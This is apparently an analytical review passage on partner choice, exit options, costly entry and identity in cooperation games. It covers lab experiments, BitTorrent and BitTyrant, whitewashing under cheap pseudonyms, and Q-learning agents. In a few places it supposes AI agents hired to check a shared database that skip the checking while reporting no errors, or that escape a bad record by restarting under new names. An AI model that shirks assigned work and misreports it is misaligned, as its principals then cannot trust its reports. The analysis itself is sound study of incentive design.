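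Partner choice can also work without information about strangers. In the experiment by Harrell and colleagues, making all links changeable raised cooperation in the last rounds by 22 percentage points when records were hidden. Showing the records added another 6 points, but their effect may be smaller than that, because cooperation was also 3 points higher on the fixed networks, where nobody saw any records. Harrell and colleagues also cite *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* (Melamed, Harrell and Simpson, 2018) as evidence that changeable links promote cooperation without reputations.

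*Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation* reports an earlier experiment that also gave people no information about potential partners. Being able to change partners increased cooperation, but only among prosocial people, who tend to care about others' payoffs as well as their own. Prosocial people cooperated more, so they kept their partners longer and therefore earned more. Other people apparently did not respond to this incentive. Self-interested agents may therefore need visible records more than the average student does. The problem of serial defectors in the models of pairs also suggests this.

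Even when strangers' records were hidden, the students knew which of their own partners had defected on them. The experiments thus give some support for partner choice without public records, but none for cases where people also cannot monitor their own partners.

### Finding the right link to cut

Suppose a cooperator in the 2011 game has five neighbours and sees only its own total. If it earns 150 points, it can work out that four neighbours cooperated and one defected, but not which one. It would gain 50 points a round by cutting the link with the defector, but lose 50 by cutting a link with a cooperator. Cutting a link at random would lose it 30 points a round on average, so it does better to keep all five. With accurate information about each neighbour, it could cut the right link and earn 200 points. It could cut all five links without that information, but would lose the 150 points.

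An agent could try to find the defector by cutting one link at a time and watching how its own total changes. This works only if the other neighbours keep behaving as before and the agent can restore a link it cut by mistake.

When a cooperator cuts a link to a defector, the defector loses 100 points a round and the cooperator saves 50, so their joint earnings fall by 50. The loss is worthwhile if the cooperator finds a better partner or the defector starts to cooperate.

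The method also requires benefits that a player can withhold from one partner at a time. On these networks, a cooperator that cuts a link stops paying for that partner, and the partner stops receiving anything from it. The four companies share a database, so an agent cannot correct an entry for only some of them, even if it knows which of the others did no checking.

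## Partnerships with noisy results and an outside option

In a pair, a cooperator that gets a bad result has only one partner to suspect, but that partner may have done its share and been unlucky. If an agent reports no errors in a database that has some, it may have skipped the checking, or it may have checked and missed them. A cooperator that leaves after every bad result will therefore lose good partners, though it will keep bad ones if it never leaves.

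### How many bad results to accept

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an honest partner's work looks bad in 10 percent of rounds and a free rider's in 60 percent. If a player leaves at the first bad result, an honest partner lasts 1/0.1 = 10 rounds on average and a free rider lasts 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7. If the player waits for two bad results in a row, a partner whose work looks bad with probability p lasts (1 + p)/p² rounds on average. That is 110 rounds for an honest partner and about 4.4 for a free rider.

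A player that waits for a second bad result thus spends fewer than three extra rounds with each free rider and gains 100 extra rounds with each honest partner. But few partnerships have 110 rounds ahead of them, which weakens the case for waiting. Suppose that outside events end 5 percent of partnerships after each round, and that half of all new partners are honest.

| The player leaves after | Rounds with an honest partner | Rounds with a free rider | Share of rounds spent with honest partners | The same share if each search takes a round |
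|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bad result | 6.9 | 1.6 | 81% | 66% |
| Two in a row | 17.2 | 3.9 | 82% | 74% |
| Three in a row | 19.7 | 6.8 | 74% | 69% |

Leaving after one bad result or two makes little difference if new partners are available at once, but waiting for two is clearly better if each search takes a round. In both cases, waiting for three is worse than two, because free riders stay much longer and most honest partners would have left for other reasons anyway.

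The strict rule of leaving at the first bad result does more harm when both partners follow it. Without outside events, two honest partners who do so stay together for only 5.3 rounds on average, since either can be unlucky.

The patient rule's weakness is that a free rider can exploit it. A partner that knows the player leaves only after two bad results in a row can shirk after every good result and work after every bad one. Such a partner lasts 27 rounds on average and shirks in 17 of them. A player that kept count over a longer period would notice that about 41 percent of the partner's results were bad, but this player looks only at the last two rounds.

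### A joint project that can fail by chance

Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017), in *Better stuck together or free to go?*, tested how people handle this problem. They had 316 people in Jena, nearly all of them students, play 32 rounds in pairs. In each round, both partners chose between a joint project and working alone, learned what the other had chosen, and then put in between 0 and 10 units of effort. If both chose the joint project, it succeeded with probability

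√(total effort/22).

Each partner received 20 units if the project succeeded and nothing if it failed, with each unit worth half a euro. Both lost the effort they had put in. In half of the sessions, one partner received 24 units for a success and the other received 16 instead. Partners saw whether the project had succeeded but never how much effort the other had made.

With equal payoffs, a pair earns most if each partner puts in about 9 units, and the project then fails 9 percent of the time. If one partner stops contributing and the other carries on, failure is four times as likely, at 36 percent, but the project still succeeds in nearly two rounds out of three.

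The treatments differed in what people could earn alone. In one, nobody could leave the joint project, and in another, working alone paid nothing. In the other three, a person working alone got a bonus of 0, 2 or 4 units of free effort, which raised the chance of success. Someone whose partner had left the joint project got no bonus. A bonus of 4 is close to the level (about 4.5) at which two people working alone could earn as much as the best possible partnership.

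| Working alone | Rounds with both in the joint project | Chance of leaving after a round together | Chance of returning after leaving | Average payoff when working alone | Average payoff overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 100% | – | – | – | 7.9 |
| Pays nothing | 98% | 1% | 68% | −1.1 | 7.9 |
| No bonus | 87% | 3% | 42% | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Bonus of 2 | 63% | 5% | 17% | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Bonus of 4 | 30% | 10% | 9% | 7.4 | 7.2 |

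People who were together in the joint project earned about 8 units a round in every treatment. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that easier exit did not change how much partners cooperated. Easier exit doesn't seem to have removed bad pairs either, since the surviving pairs would then have earned more than pairs who could not separate. But it did lower overall earnings, significantly when the bonus was 2 or 4. Part of the loss fell on people whose partner had left. They earned only 2.7 to 4 units a round, and when the bonus was 4, people spent 12 percent of their rounds in this position.

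This experiment tests exit without partner choice. Someone who left could only work alone, and everyone had the same three partners in turn, for 8, 14 and 10 rounds, whatever they did. A contributor could not leave a free rider to find another contributor, so leaving could not produce assortment. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against leaving to find a better partner, but it is good evidence that people often leave partnerships they would have done better to keep.

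### Why people left

A selfish player who considers only the current round should stay if the partner's expected effort, multiplied by the probability that the partner stays, exceeds the bonus for working alone. With a bonus of 4 and a partner who puts in 5 units, the player should stay if the partner is more than 80 percent likely to stay.

People who left were only slightly too optimistic about their partner's effort, but they underestimated the chance that the partner would stay by about 20 percentage points in most treatments and by 29 in the treatment with a bonus of 4. In the example, someone whose partner is 90 percent likely to stay would estimate 61 percent and leave. In 49 of the 61 exits that Gaudeul and colleagues analysed in the treatment with a bonus of 4, the person leaving expected enough effort from their partner to justify staying if the partner also stayed. The fear of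 being left affected decisions only through this calculation, so the problem seems to have been a bad forecast rather than a dislike of being abandoned. An agent with better forecasts might avoid this mistake.

When the last result was a success, people were also about 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to stay, even after allowing for how it changed their expectations. They were no more likely to leave after two failures in a row than after one, but each further success made them less likely to leave. People were also more likely to leave if they thought they were putting in more effort than their partner.

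When working alone paid little, comparing payoffs did not explain who left, and many who left soon came back. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret these exits as punishment for failure. If so, the punishment was mostly ineffective, because people whose partner had left did not put in more effort when the partner returned, except in the treatment with a bonus of 2.

In theory, leaving should be a good way to express dissatisfaction when effort is hidden. Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2015) point out in *Of the stability of partnerships when individuals have outside options* that a partner may mistake low effort for bad luck but cannot overlook a departure. However, people may also leave because they prefer to work alone, and this explanation becomes more likely as working alone becomes more attractive. Experiments on fines show a similar problem. When results are noisy, people punish too much,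 and cooperative partners are almost as likely to suffer as uncooperative ones.

An experiment by Wilson and Wu (2014) appears to contradict these results. People played a prisoner's dilemma with random outcomes, could not see what their partner had done, and could end the partnership permanently. Cooperation within partnerships was higher on average when they had this option. But Gaudeul and colleagues object that partnerships with the option ended sooner, so early rounds, when people cooperate more anyway, made up more of the average.

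If people leave mainly because they expect to be left, partners could help each other by giving up some of their freedom to leave, as Gaudeul and colleagues recommend. A notice period would be one way to do this. It would also protect free riders while it lasted, so it should probably be short where they are common.

### Choosing to enter and threatening to leave

An option not to take part could raise contributions in two ways. Cooperators may be more willing to enter, or the threat of leaving may discipline free riders. Nosenzo and Tufano (2015), in *Entry or Exit?*, separated the two with a game that students in Nottingham played only once. Two players had 20 tokens each. A token was worth 3 points to a player who kept it, and 2 points to each player if contributed. A player who contributes g when the partner contributes h therefore earns

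60 − g + 2h.

Each player earned 60 points if neither contributed and 80 if both contributed everything. In the entry treatment, players decided beforehand whether to play or take 61 points. In the exit treatment, they first contributed and saw each other's contributions. Either player could then cancel the game, which gave each of them 61 points.

Contributions averaged 22 percent both in the baseline and with the entry option, and 47 percent with the exit option. The exit option reduced the share of players contributing nothing from 43 to 25 percent and raised the share contributing everything from 6 to 24 percent.

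The entry option failed even though cooperators were more optimistic than free riders. In an earlier game, cooperators expected 48 percent of the others to cooperate, while defectors expected only 31 percent. But this made no significant difference to who entered. Those who entered described themselves as willing to take risks. Raising the payment for staying out from 61 to 70 points reduced the share who entered to half, but entrants still contributed only about 22 percent.

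The success of the exit option is harder to interpret, because the threat to cancel is weak among selfish players. A player who has contributed 20 tokens gains by cancelling only if the partner contributed 10 or fewer. If the partner contributes 11, the player earns 62 points, one more than from cancelling, and the partner earns 89. Each player therefore has a reason to contribute little more than half as much as the other, and in equilibrium neither contributes more than two tokens.

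The students contributed far more than that, probably because they expected annoyed players to cancel. Players cancelled in 80 percent of cases when they had contributed more than their partner. Some may have lost points by cancelling, which would make it a form of punishment. A selfish agent would not cancel at a loss, and other agents would have no reason to fear that it might.

The exit option also made it safe to contribute, since a player who had contributed more than the other could cancel and receive 61 points. Nosenzo and Tufano consider the threat of exit more important than this protection, but the experiment does not separate their effects. Exit does not offer the same protection when contributing means doing work, because an agent that withdraws after checking half a database does not get its computing time back.

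Higher contributions did not make people better off. Average earnings were 64.6 points, compared with 64.5 in the baseline, because at least one player cancelled in 76 percent of pairs. Players in the other pairs earned 76.4 points on average. Nosenzo and Tufano caution that the earnings result may depend on the payment for leaving and on people playing only once.

### How attractive the outside option should be

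In a repeated game, players can respond after someone has left. In *Voluntary participation and cooperation in a collective-good game*, Boun My and Chalvignac had 135 students play 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. Everyone had 10 tokens a round, and each token contributed paid 0.75 to every participant. In two of the three treatments, players could sit out a round and receive either 11 or 16 tokens.

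Unlike in the model of Hauert and colleagues, sitting out did not raise the return for those who remained, so each contributor who left reduced the others' earnings. As contributions fell, the outside option also became attractive to contributors before free riders. A full contributor earns 7.5 tokens plus 3 for every token that the other four contribute on average. If the outside option pays 16 tokens, a full contributor does better to leave once the others' average falls below 2.8 tokens, and a free rider once it falls below 2. If it pays 11, the full contributor's threshold drops to 1.2.

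| | No option to sit out | Sitting out pays 11 | Sitting out pays 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 43% | 33% | 35% |
| Rounds in which players sat out | – | 3.5% | 16% |
| Change in contributions from first half to second half | −22% | −25% | −16% |
| The same, without the first and last three rounds | −14% | −18% | −4% |

Neither option raised average contributions, but the higher payment slowed their decline. With that payment, contributions by those who took part rose by 3 percent, excluding the first and last three rounds. In about a third of the groups with this payment, high contributors left first. The remaining members then earned little and either left too or contributed more, after which some of those who had left came back.

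This is a modest success. The difference in trend between the higher payment and the baseline was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), with nine groups in each treatment. It also depends partly on excluding players who sat out and the rounds in which contributions usually collapse. Boun My and Chalvignac suggest that contributions fell faster at first because dissatisfied players left immediately instead of gradually contributing less. The outside option helped some groups recover but did not make the average group more cooperative.

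Together with the joint-project experiment, this result suggests a trade-off in setting the outside option. Players can't credibly threaten to leave if it pays too little, but they leave partnerships that were working if it pays nearly as much as cooperation. The best level probably depends on how well players can tell a free rider from an unlucky partner. In Boun My and Chalvignac's experiment, players at least knew exactly how much the group had contributed.

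### Exit combined with fines or rewards

An option to leave can also change how well other incentives work. Bravo and Squazzoni (2013), in *Exit, Punishment and Rewards in Commons Dilemmas*, had 144 students in Brescia play in groups of six that changed every round. Helping cost a player 10 units and gave the other five a total of 20. After ten practice rounds, each session of 24 students played ten rounds under one of six sets of rules. In some sessions, an outside authority either fined each player who did not help or paid each player who did. The fine and the payment were both 5 units, too small to make helping the selfish choice. In half of the sessions, players could sit out and receive nothing.

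| | Helped, everyone must play | Helped, players may sit out | Gain in units, everyone must play | Gain in units, players may sit out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 15% | 21% | 15 | 21 |
| Fine for not helping | 55% | 45% | 33 | 15 |
| Reward for helping | 32% | 49% | 48 | 72 |

The option to sit out made no significant difference by itself, and players used it only 1 percent of the time. Free riders could never lose by taking part, so they had no reason to sit out.

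With fines, the option to sit out let free riders avoid paying. Players sat out 15 percent of the time, and those who had helped least in the practice rounds sat out most often. The 45 percent figure seems to count only those who took part. The reported earnings imply that people helped in only about 38 percent of all choices, well below the 55 percent under compulsory play. Sasaki's model predicts the opposite, that the option to abstain makes small fines more effective.

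With rewards, the option to sit out raised cooperation from 32 to 49 percent, although players hardly ever used it. Bravo and Squazzoni think the combination led people to see the game as voluntary and to expect more help from others. An agent that only compared payoffs would have no reason to respond this way, because the option changes nothing for a player who never uses it. The result comes from a single session for each set of rules. Groups within a session mixed every round, so one session that happened to start well could account for much of the difference.

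About 24 of the 72 units gained with rewards came from the authority, so helping itself produced about 48. Under compulsory play with fines, helping produced about 55 units, of which the authority took 22. Compulsory play with fines would therefore have been better if the authority could return the fines to the players.

A field experiment with a more varied group of people also supports compulsory play with punishment. For *Voluntary play increases cooperation in the presence of punishment*, Pancotto, Righi and Takács (2023) recruited 236 adults from several Italian towns to play a public goods game in groups of four, with and without an option to stay out, and with and without punishment. Despite the paper's title, punishment increased cooperation more than any other rule, and it worked better when everyone had to play. Their working paper of the same title (Pancotto, Righi and Takács,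 2020) reported that the option to stay out encouraged cooperation when there was no punishment.

The experiment deserves considerable weight because the same people played under the different rules, and because most of the other experiments included only students or online workers. But participants played the games one after another, so what they learned in one may have affected the next, and 34 percent of them were still students, compared with 12 percent of the population. More cooperation does not necessarily mean higher earnings, and Alsobay and colleagues found that the effect of punishment often depended on combinations of a game's features. For example, how much a longer game helped depended on whether players could communicate.

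Pancotto and colleagues found that the people who stayed out of the Italian game whenever they could still contributed something when they had to play. They also did not punish cooperators to any significant extent, and most of that punishment came from free riders. An option to stay out can therefore reduce the contributions a group receives.

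## File-sharing software, new identities and costly entry

File-sharing programs are a real-world case of the free-rider problem. Their users are strangers who can leave at any time and return under another name. In a peer-to-peer network, users' computers send files directly to each other. Uploading takes up a user's connection and benefits somebody else, so a selfish user downloads files and shares none.

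### Free riding on Gnutella

Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, let people download files without sharing any. For *Free riding on Gnutella*, Adar and Huberman (2000) recorded messages on the network for 24 hours in August 2000. Of the 33,335 computers in their sample, 66 percent shared no files. The top 1 percent shared 37 percent of all files, and the top 20 percent shared 98 percent.

Many users who did share files contributed little of use. Among computers that shared files, 63 percent never answered a search request during the recording, and the number of files a computer shared was almost unrelated to the number of requests it answered. A rule that only counts contributions encourages people to make worthless ones. Adar and Huberman recall that older bulletin boards, which required users to upload before they could download, received bad artwork and randomly generated text.

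The study could not measure how much each user downloaded, so some of the 66 percent may have taken little from the network. Its warning that free riding might cause such systems to collapse is also open to dispute. *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* finds in a theoretical model that these systems can work well despite heavy free riding, although *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) reported that Gnutella's performance was getting worse.

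### BitTorrent's rule

BitTorrent made downloading depend on uploading. As Cohen (2003) explains in *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, the software cuts a file into pieces, typically of a quarter of a megabyte, and people who are downloading the same file exchange the pieces they have. A server called a tracker gives each program a random list of others to contact. Each program then chooses its partners as follows:

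1. It measures how fast each of the others is currently sending it data, using an average over about 20 seconds.
2. Every ten seconds, it selects those that are sending fastest and uploads to them. By default, a program uploads to four others at a time.
3. It also keeps one place for a program chosen without regard to speed, and gives this place to another program every 30 seconds.
4. If a partner has sent nothing for more than a minute, it stops uploading to that partner, except in the place described in step 3.

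The third step lets a program find better partners and gives newcomers something to trade. Thirty seconds is long enough for the upload to reach full speed and for the other side to respond. Cohen compares this step to cooperating on the first move of a prisoner's dilemma.

A program drops a slow partner to free capacity for a faster one, and it would do so even if the slow partner never detected it, so this is not punishment. The rule requires very little information, and no reports from others or long records. A program measures how fast it receives data from each partner and checks every piece against a fingerprint published with the file, so a partner cannot get credit for sending bad data. An earlier version of the software used long-term totals, but it performed poorly because the value of a connection changes so quickly. The rule works only because a program can refuse one partner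 and still serve the others, as on the networks where people could cut single links.

The rule slows free riders down but does not shut them out. If every program divides its upload speed equally among four chosen partners and one random one, a program that uploads nothing still receives about a fifth of the average speed, because the others sometimes pick it at random. It needs five times as long to download the file, which a patient user may accept. The incentive to upload also disappears once a program has the whole file, and Cohen notes that users often stop uploading then.

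### How BitTyrant exploited it

A program can also benefit by uploading no more than it needs to. Under BitTorrent's rule, a program gets a share of a partner's uploads if it is among that partner's fastest suppliers, and uploading any faster gets it nothing more from that partner. Levin, LaCurts and colleagues (2008), in *BitTorrent is an Auction*, therefore model the system as an auction and reject the usual description of it as tit-for-tat.

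Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2007), in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, estimated how much more programs were uploading than they needed to. In April 2006 they observed about 300,000 internet addresses and used the upload speeds they measured to model the standard software. In the model, a program sending 100 kilobytes a second to each partner could cut this to 15 and lower its chance of getting anything back by only 1 percent. A further cut to 10 would lower the chance by roughly 40 percent. Fast programs were therefore giving away much of their capacity. In the measurements, programs that sent the researchers' client about 250 kilobytes a second were downloading at only about 150.

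Random search is a slow way for fast programs to find each other, though in theory they should do so and trade at high speed. In the model, a program with a very fast connection (6,400 kilobytes a second) would transfer more than 4 gigabytes before it found enough partners of its own speed, and most downloads end long before that.

Piatek and colleagues then built BitTyrant, a modified program that looks for partners that give the most in return for its uploads. For each possible partner, it estimates the lowest upload speed that will earn something in return and the download speed it will get. It ranks partners by the ratio of download speed to upload speed and uploads to those at the top until it runs out of capacity. If a partner does not reciprocate, BitTyrant raises the upload speed it offers by 20 percent. If a partner has reciprocated for three rounds, BitTyrant lowers that speed by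 10 percent.

The researchers ran BitTyrant and an ordinary program side by side in 114 real groups of downloaders, with both programs limited to uploading 128 kilobytes a second. BitTyrant was 1.72 times as fast in the median case and at least twice as fast in a quarter of cases. It used its full upload capacity in this test, so its advantage came from allocating that capacity more carefully.

The effect on everyone else depends on what such programs do with the capacity they save. In a test with 350 computers, downloads were faster when all of them ran BitTyrant and uploaded as much as they could, because fast programs used their full capacity sooner. But a selfish program gains nothing by uploading beyond the point where its own download stops improving. When the fastest programs stopped there, the average download time rose from 314 to 733 seconds for a slow program, and from 108 to 190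 seconds for one with an upload speed of 100 kilobytes a second.

Partner choice thus gave programs a reason to upload something, but less than they were uploading. Piatek and colleagues attribute the extra uploading to users who ran the software unchanged and did not try to cheat. An AI agent that looks for the best strategy is less likely to keep such a default.

### Returning under a new name

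Under BitTorrent's basic rule, programs keep so little history that changing names gains them almost nothing. Azureus, the most popular program in the 2006 measurements, did keep some history, and it was less likely to give its random place to a program that had taken more data from it than it gave back. Piatek and colleagues point out that a program could erase this deficit by disconnecting and returning with a new identifier. They left the trick out of BitTyrant because other programs could easily stop it by remembering internet addresses.

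Dropping a bad record in this way is called whitewashing, and it is a problem for any community that relies on records. Friedman and Resnick (1999; later journal version 2001) analyse it in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, members of a large community meet at random each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and a player who defects on a cooperator earns 2 while the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fixed share of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every identifier, but a player can take a new identifier at any time for free.

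If identifiers were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, and hardly anyone would defect. But if identifiers are free, serial defectors can return as newcomers. Everyone could instead respond to any defection by defecting from then on. In theory this works even with free identifiers, but a single mistake ends cooperation for good, and in a large community somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

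A more robust solution is to put newcomers at a disadvantage. When an established player meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects. A player who has spoiled its record must start again as a newcomer, so it faces this disadvantage a second time.

The required dues are easy to calculate if mistakes are rare. Suppose that a tenth of the players leave after each round. A player who defects on a cooperator gains 1. It is still there in the next round with probability 0.9, and now it is a newcomer. In nine cases out of ten it meets an established player, who exploits it, and it loses 2 compared with cooperation. Otherwise it meets another newcomer, whom it could have exploited if it had kept its old name, and it misses a gain of 1. The average loss is 1.9. If established players exploit newcomers in a fraction q of rounds, chosen by a public random signal, defection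 does not pay as long as

0.9 × 1.9 × q ≥ 1,

so q must be at least 0.58.

Honest newcomers owe these dues too. If a share α of players leaves after each round, the average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). Distrust of newcomers therefore lowers payoffs more when turnover is higher. The loss is 1 percent if players stay for 50 rounds on average, 5 percent if they stay for ten, and 11 percent if they stay for five.

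Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better in a large community where players occasionally make mistakes. To deter defection, an established identity must be worth sufficiently more than a new one. Exploiting newcomers creates this difference with the smallest total loss, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to the other player. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a newcomer who cooperates with a defector loses 3 compared with mutual cooperation, but the defector gains 2, so the pair loses only 1. In the trust-building phase of the models of pairs, both players defect and the pair loses 4 in each round.

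Online trade between strangers sometimes follows the same pattern. Friedman and Resnick cite a study of people who swapped cards for the game *Magic*. The trader without a reputation had to send a card first and risk getting nothing back.

### Paying for an identity

A community can also charge for each identity and then trust newcomers immediately. With the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects on a cooperator gains 2 now, but its name is then worthless and it must pay a fee F for another one in the next round. With a discount factor d, defecting brings no net gain if dF is at least 2, so the fee must be at least 2/d, which is about 2.22 when d is 0.9.

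At this fee, a player who defects and buys a new name every round keeps 5 − 2.22 = 2.78 a round, while a cooperator pays once and earns 3 a round. Both plans are worth 27.8 in total, and any higher fee makes cooperation better. Even if the fees are lost, newcomers do better than they would with two opening rounds of mutual defection, which make a new match worth 26.2. If the community shares the fees among its members, cooperators as a group lose nothing.

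The fee deters defection only because a defector has to pay it repeatedly, so other players must be able to see who defected and refuse to deal with that name. If they cannot, a single payment attracts free riders, who would pay more to get in than cooperators would because they gain 5 a round from being among cooperators, while a cooperator gains 3.

Friedman and Resnick add that a single entry fee rarely suits everyone. If some players have ten times as much at stake, the fee needed to deter them from defecting is 22.2. An ordinary player who expects to stay for five rounds can earn at most 12.3, so it won't join. Sharing the fees among players does not solve this, because those who leave early do not get their money back and others may stay only to collect a share. A deposit that an authority confiscates from defectors would avoid charging honest players, but this is a fine, and someone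 has to decide who deserves it.

Their preferred solution is an identity that each person can obtain only once in a given community. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and certifies a new pseudonym without seeing it, as if signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so it knows that the applicant has a pseudonym but not which one. People may still use ordinary names, but others defect against anyone who does, which gives everyone a reason to use the permanent one. Players then cooperate fully apart from mistakes, and newcomers don't have to accept defection before others cooperate with them. The scheme can still fail if people borrow others' real identities to obtain extra pseudonyms.

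AI agents make this harder, because an owner can easily restart an agent under a new name or run many copies of it. A permanent identity would therefore probably have to belong to the owner. In the database example, each of the four companies would have one identity for the project, and every copy of its agent would add to the same record. A company could not escape a bad record by replacing its agent, and a new agent from a reliable company would not be distrusted as a newcomer. This matters because many agents may exist for only one short task, and distrusting newcomers does more harm as turnover rises. But a company that can cheaply set up subsidiaries can still use a new one to escape a bad record, and a good record may mislead others after the company has switched to a different model.

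### Groups that demand a sacrifice

Some groups demand sacrifices that seem to benefit nobody, such as hazing in fraternities or strict rules in religious communities. Iannaccone proposed in 1992 that such demands can keep free riders out. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013) tested this idea in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*. The details and figures here come from a 2010 manuscript of the study.

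The experiment used a public goods game with groups of four. Each person had 10 tokens, and every token in the pool paid 0.40 experimental dollars to each member. In the ordinary version, a kept token was worth 1 dollar. In the version with sacrifice, people stated how much they wanted kept tokens to be worth in their group, from 0.55 to 0.95 dollars. The computer put the four people with the highest figures together, then the next four, and so on. Within each group, a kept token was worth the average of the four members' figures, and nobody received the difference between that average and 1 dollar.

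The cost falls most heavily on free riders. When the value of a kept token drops from 0.95 to 0.55 dollars, someone who contributes none of their 10 tokens loses 4 dollars, while someone who contributes all 10 loses nothing. A flat fee of 4 dollars would cost both the same.

The main experiment had 120 students at George Mason University, who played one round of the ordinary game and two with sacrifice. Before each round, they stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, and the researchers used these answers to identify free riders and conditional cooperators. Half of the students played the ordinary game first. None of the 12 free riders identified in that round chose a costly group in the next, compared with 56 percent of the 25 conditional cooperators. In the first round with sacrifice, among all 120 students, free riders made up 9 percent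 of the members of costly groups and 41 percent of the members of other groups.

People in costly groups might also contribute more because keeping tokens is less attractive there. To separate this effect from sorting, Aimone and colleagues assigned another 40 students to groups at random. The table shows average contributions out of 10 tokens.

| Value of a kept token | First round with sacrifice, chosen groups | First round with sacrifice, random groups | Second round with sacrifice, chosen groups | Second round with sacrifice, random groups |
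|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.65 | 7.00 | 4.06 | 7.25 | 4.38 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 3.59 | 2.67 | 2.96 | 4.17 |
| 0.95 | 1.92 | 4.50 | 1.40 | 1.83 |

In the groups with the largest sacrifice, people who had chosen a sacrifice contributed about 3 tokens more than people who had not, which is good evidence of sorting. The evidence for a direct effect of the sacrifice is weaker, because in the random groups, people facing the largest sacrifice contributed slightly less than those facing the smallest in the first round and much more in the second. Only 12 people were in the chosen groups with the largest sacrifice in the first round and 20 in the second, so the exact figures are uncertain.

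Average earnings rose slightly with the size of the sacrifice, though the first-round trend was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). Higher contributions thus slightly more than offset what was sacrificed.

Free riders may stay away partly because they see the cost differently. *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action* reports another experiment, in which 30 percent of selfish players described an expensive signal as a waste of resources, compared with 14 percent of cooperators. There was no such gap when the signal was cheap.

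The sacrifice stops working if free riders are willing to make it. Moving from a group where kept tokens are worth 0.95 to one where they are worth 0.60 costs a free rider 3.5 dollars. The free rider recovers this if the other three members each contribute about 2.9 tokens more than members of the first group, and in the first round with sacrifice the difference was about 5. Aimone and colleagues found some "infiltrators", who chose costly groups and contributed little. They estimate that infiltrating most kinds of group raised a free rider's earnings by 1 dollar or less on average and paid off only about half the time, because people could not know which partners they would get. An agent that predicts its partners better, or is less averse to risk, would infiltrate more often. As more free riders enter the costly groups, contributions there fall until entering is no longer profitable, so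 some free riders remain even in theory.

Aimone and colleagues recommend sacrifice for groups that find it hard to monitor their members, because nobody has to know who contributed. But sacrifice relies on some members wanting to contribute for reasons other than money. In the experiment, a kept token was worth at least $0.55, while a contributed one returned only $0.40 to the contributor. If all players cared only about their own earnings, they would choose the smallest sacrifice and contribute nothing.

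A larger sacrifice could work even for such players. If kept tokens were worth less than 0.40 dollars, each player would do best to contribute everything, and each would earn 16 dollars instead of the 10 they would earn in an ordinary game where nobody contributed. The rule would then cost the members nothing, because nobody would keep any tokens. The four companies could try something similar by running their agents on machines that can only check the database. An agent that skipped the checking could not use the computing time for anything else, although its owner might still save on electricity.

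## Reinforcement learners that choose or leave partners

Reinforcement learners are a good test of whether partner choice works when agents care only about their own payoffs, because they start without a strategy and learn to repeat whatever has earned them the most. People, by contrast, bring habits to an experiment, such as contributing because others do, and BitTorrent's programs follow rules that a programmer wrote.

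### How Q-learning works

Most of these studies use a method called Q-learning. For every situation it can recognise, an agent stores one number per action, its Q-value. This is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will receive from now on if it takes that action. After acting, the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards what it observed:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (observed reward − old estimate).

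The learning rate α is often 0.05. At that rate, an agent that expected 40 points from cooperating and received 50 raises its estimate to 40.5. It can do this without knowing the rules of the game or what the other agents earn.

An agent must sometimes take an action that looks worse, because it would otherwise never discover that the action has become better. Some studies make agents choose at random in a fixed share of cases, such as 5 percent. Others use Boltzmann exploration, in which an agent is less likely to take an action the worse it looks. In the two studies of leaving described below, an agent choosing between two actions picks the one with the higher Q-value 73 percent of the time if the values differ by 1 point, 88 percent if they differ by 2, and 98 percent if they differ by 4.

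Q-learners that meet at random learn to defect, because defecting earns more in every game and an agent's actions don't affect whom it meets next.

### Picking partners by their last move

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), each of 20 learners started a round by seeing the others' most recent actions and choosing a partner, who could not refuse. The pair then played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Agents chosen by several others played several games in that round.

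Partner choice helped defectors at first. After about 2,500 episodes (each a fixed number of rounds, after which the agents update their estimates), the agents had learned to pick partners who had just cooperated, but mostly to exploit them. Cooperators still gained something from their popularity, because they played more games and no payoff was below zero. From about episode 5,000, more agents learned tit-for-tat, and partners then often defected against a known defector that had picked them. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome after about 10,000 episodes and occurred in a large majority of games after about 15,000.

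Tit-for-tat agents kept defectors in check, but retaliating made them look like defectors in the next round, so fewer agents picked them. During the transition, they therefore earned less than agents that always cooperated, which benefited from the retaliation. More random exploration sped up the transition but left less cooperation at the end. With too little exploration, the agents failed to reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

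Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, object that a record of one move is easy to fake, since an agent could cooperate occasionally to attract partners and then exploit them. An agent with a better memory could learn to do this deliberately, but these learners could not, because in the game they saw only their partner's last move and not their own.

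### Learning when to leave

Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, let learners leave a partner but not choose a new one. Twenty agents played episodes of 20 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each round, either member of a pair could leave, and the computer then paired the available agents at random. Agents saw their current partner's last move, even if that partner had made it against another agent.

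In the first 500 episodes, the agents learned to defect and changed partners most of the time. By episode 3,000, many had learned to stay either with any partner or only with cooperators (Out-for-Tat), but most still defected in the game. Cooperation spread only after these two rules had become dominant. By episode 100,000, nearly 80 percent of the agents cooperated, and the rate levelled off at about 85 percent by episode 200,000.

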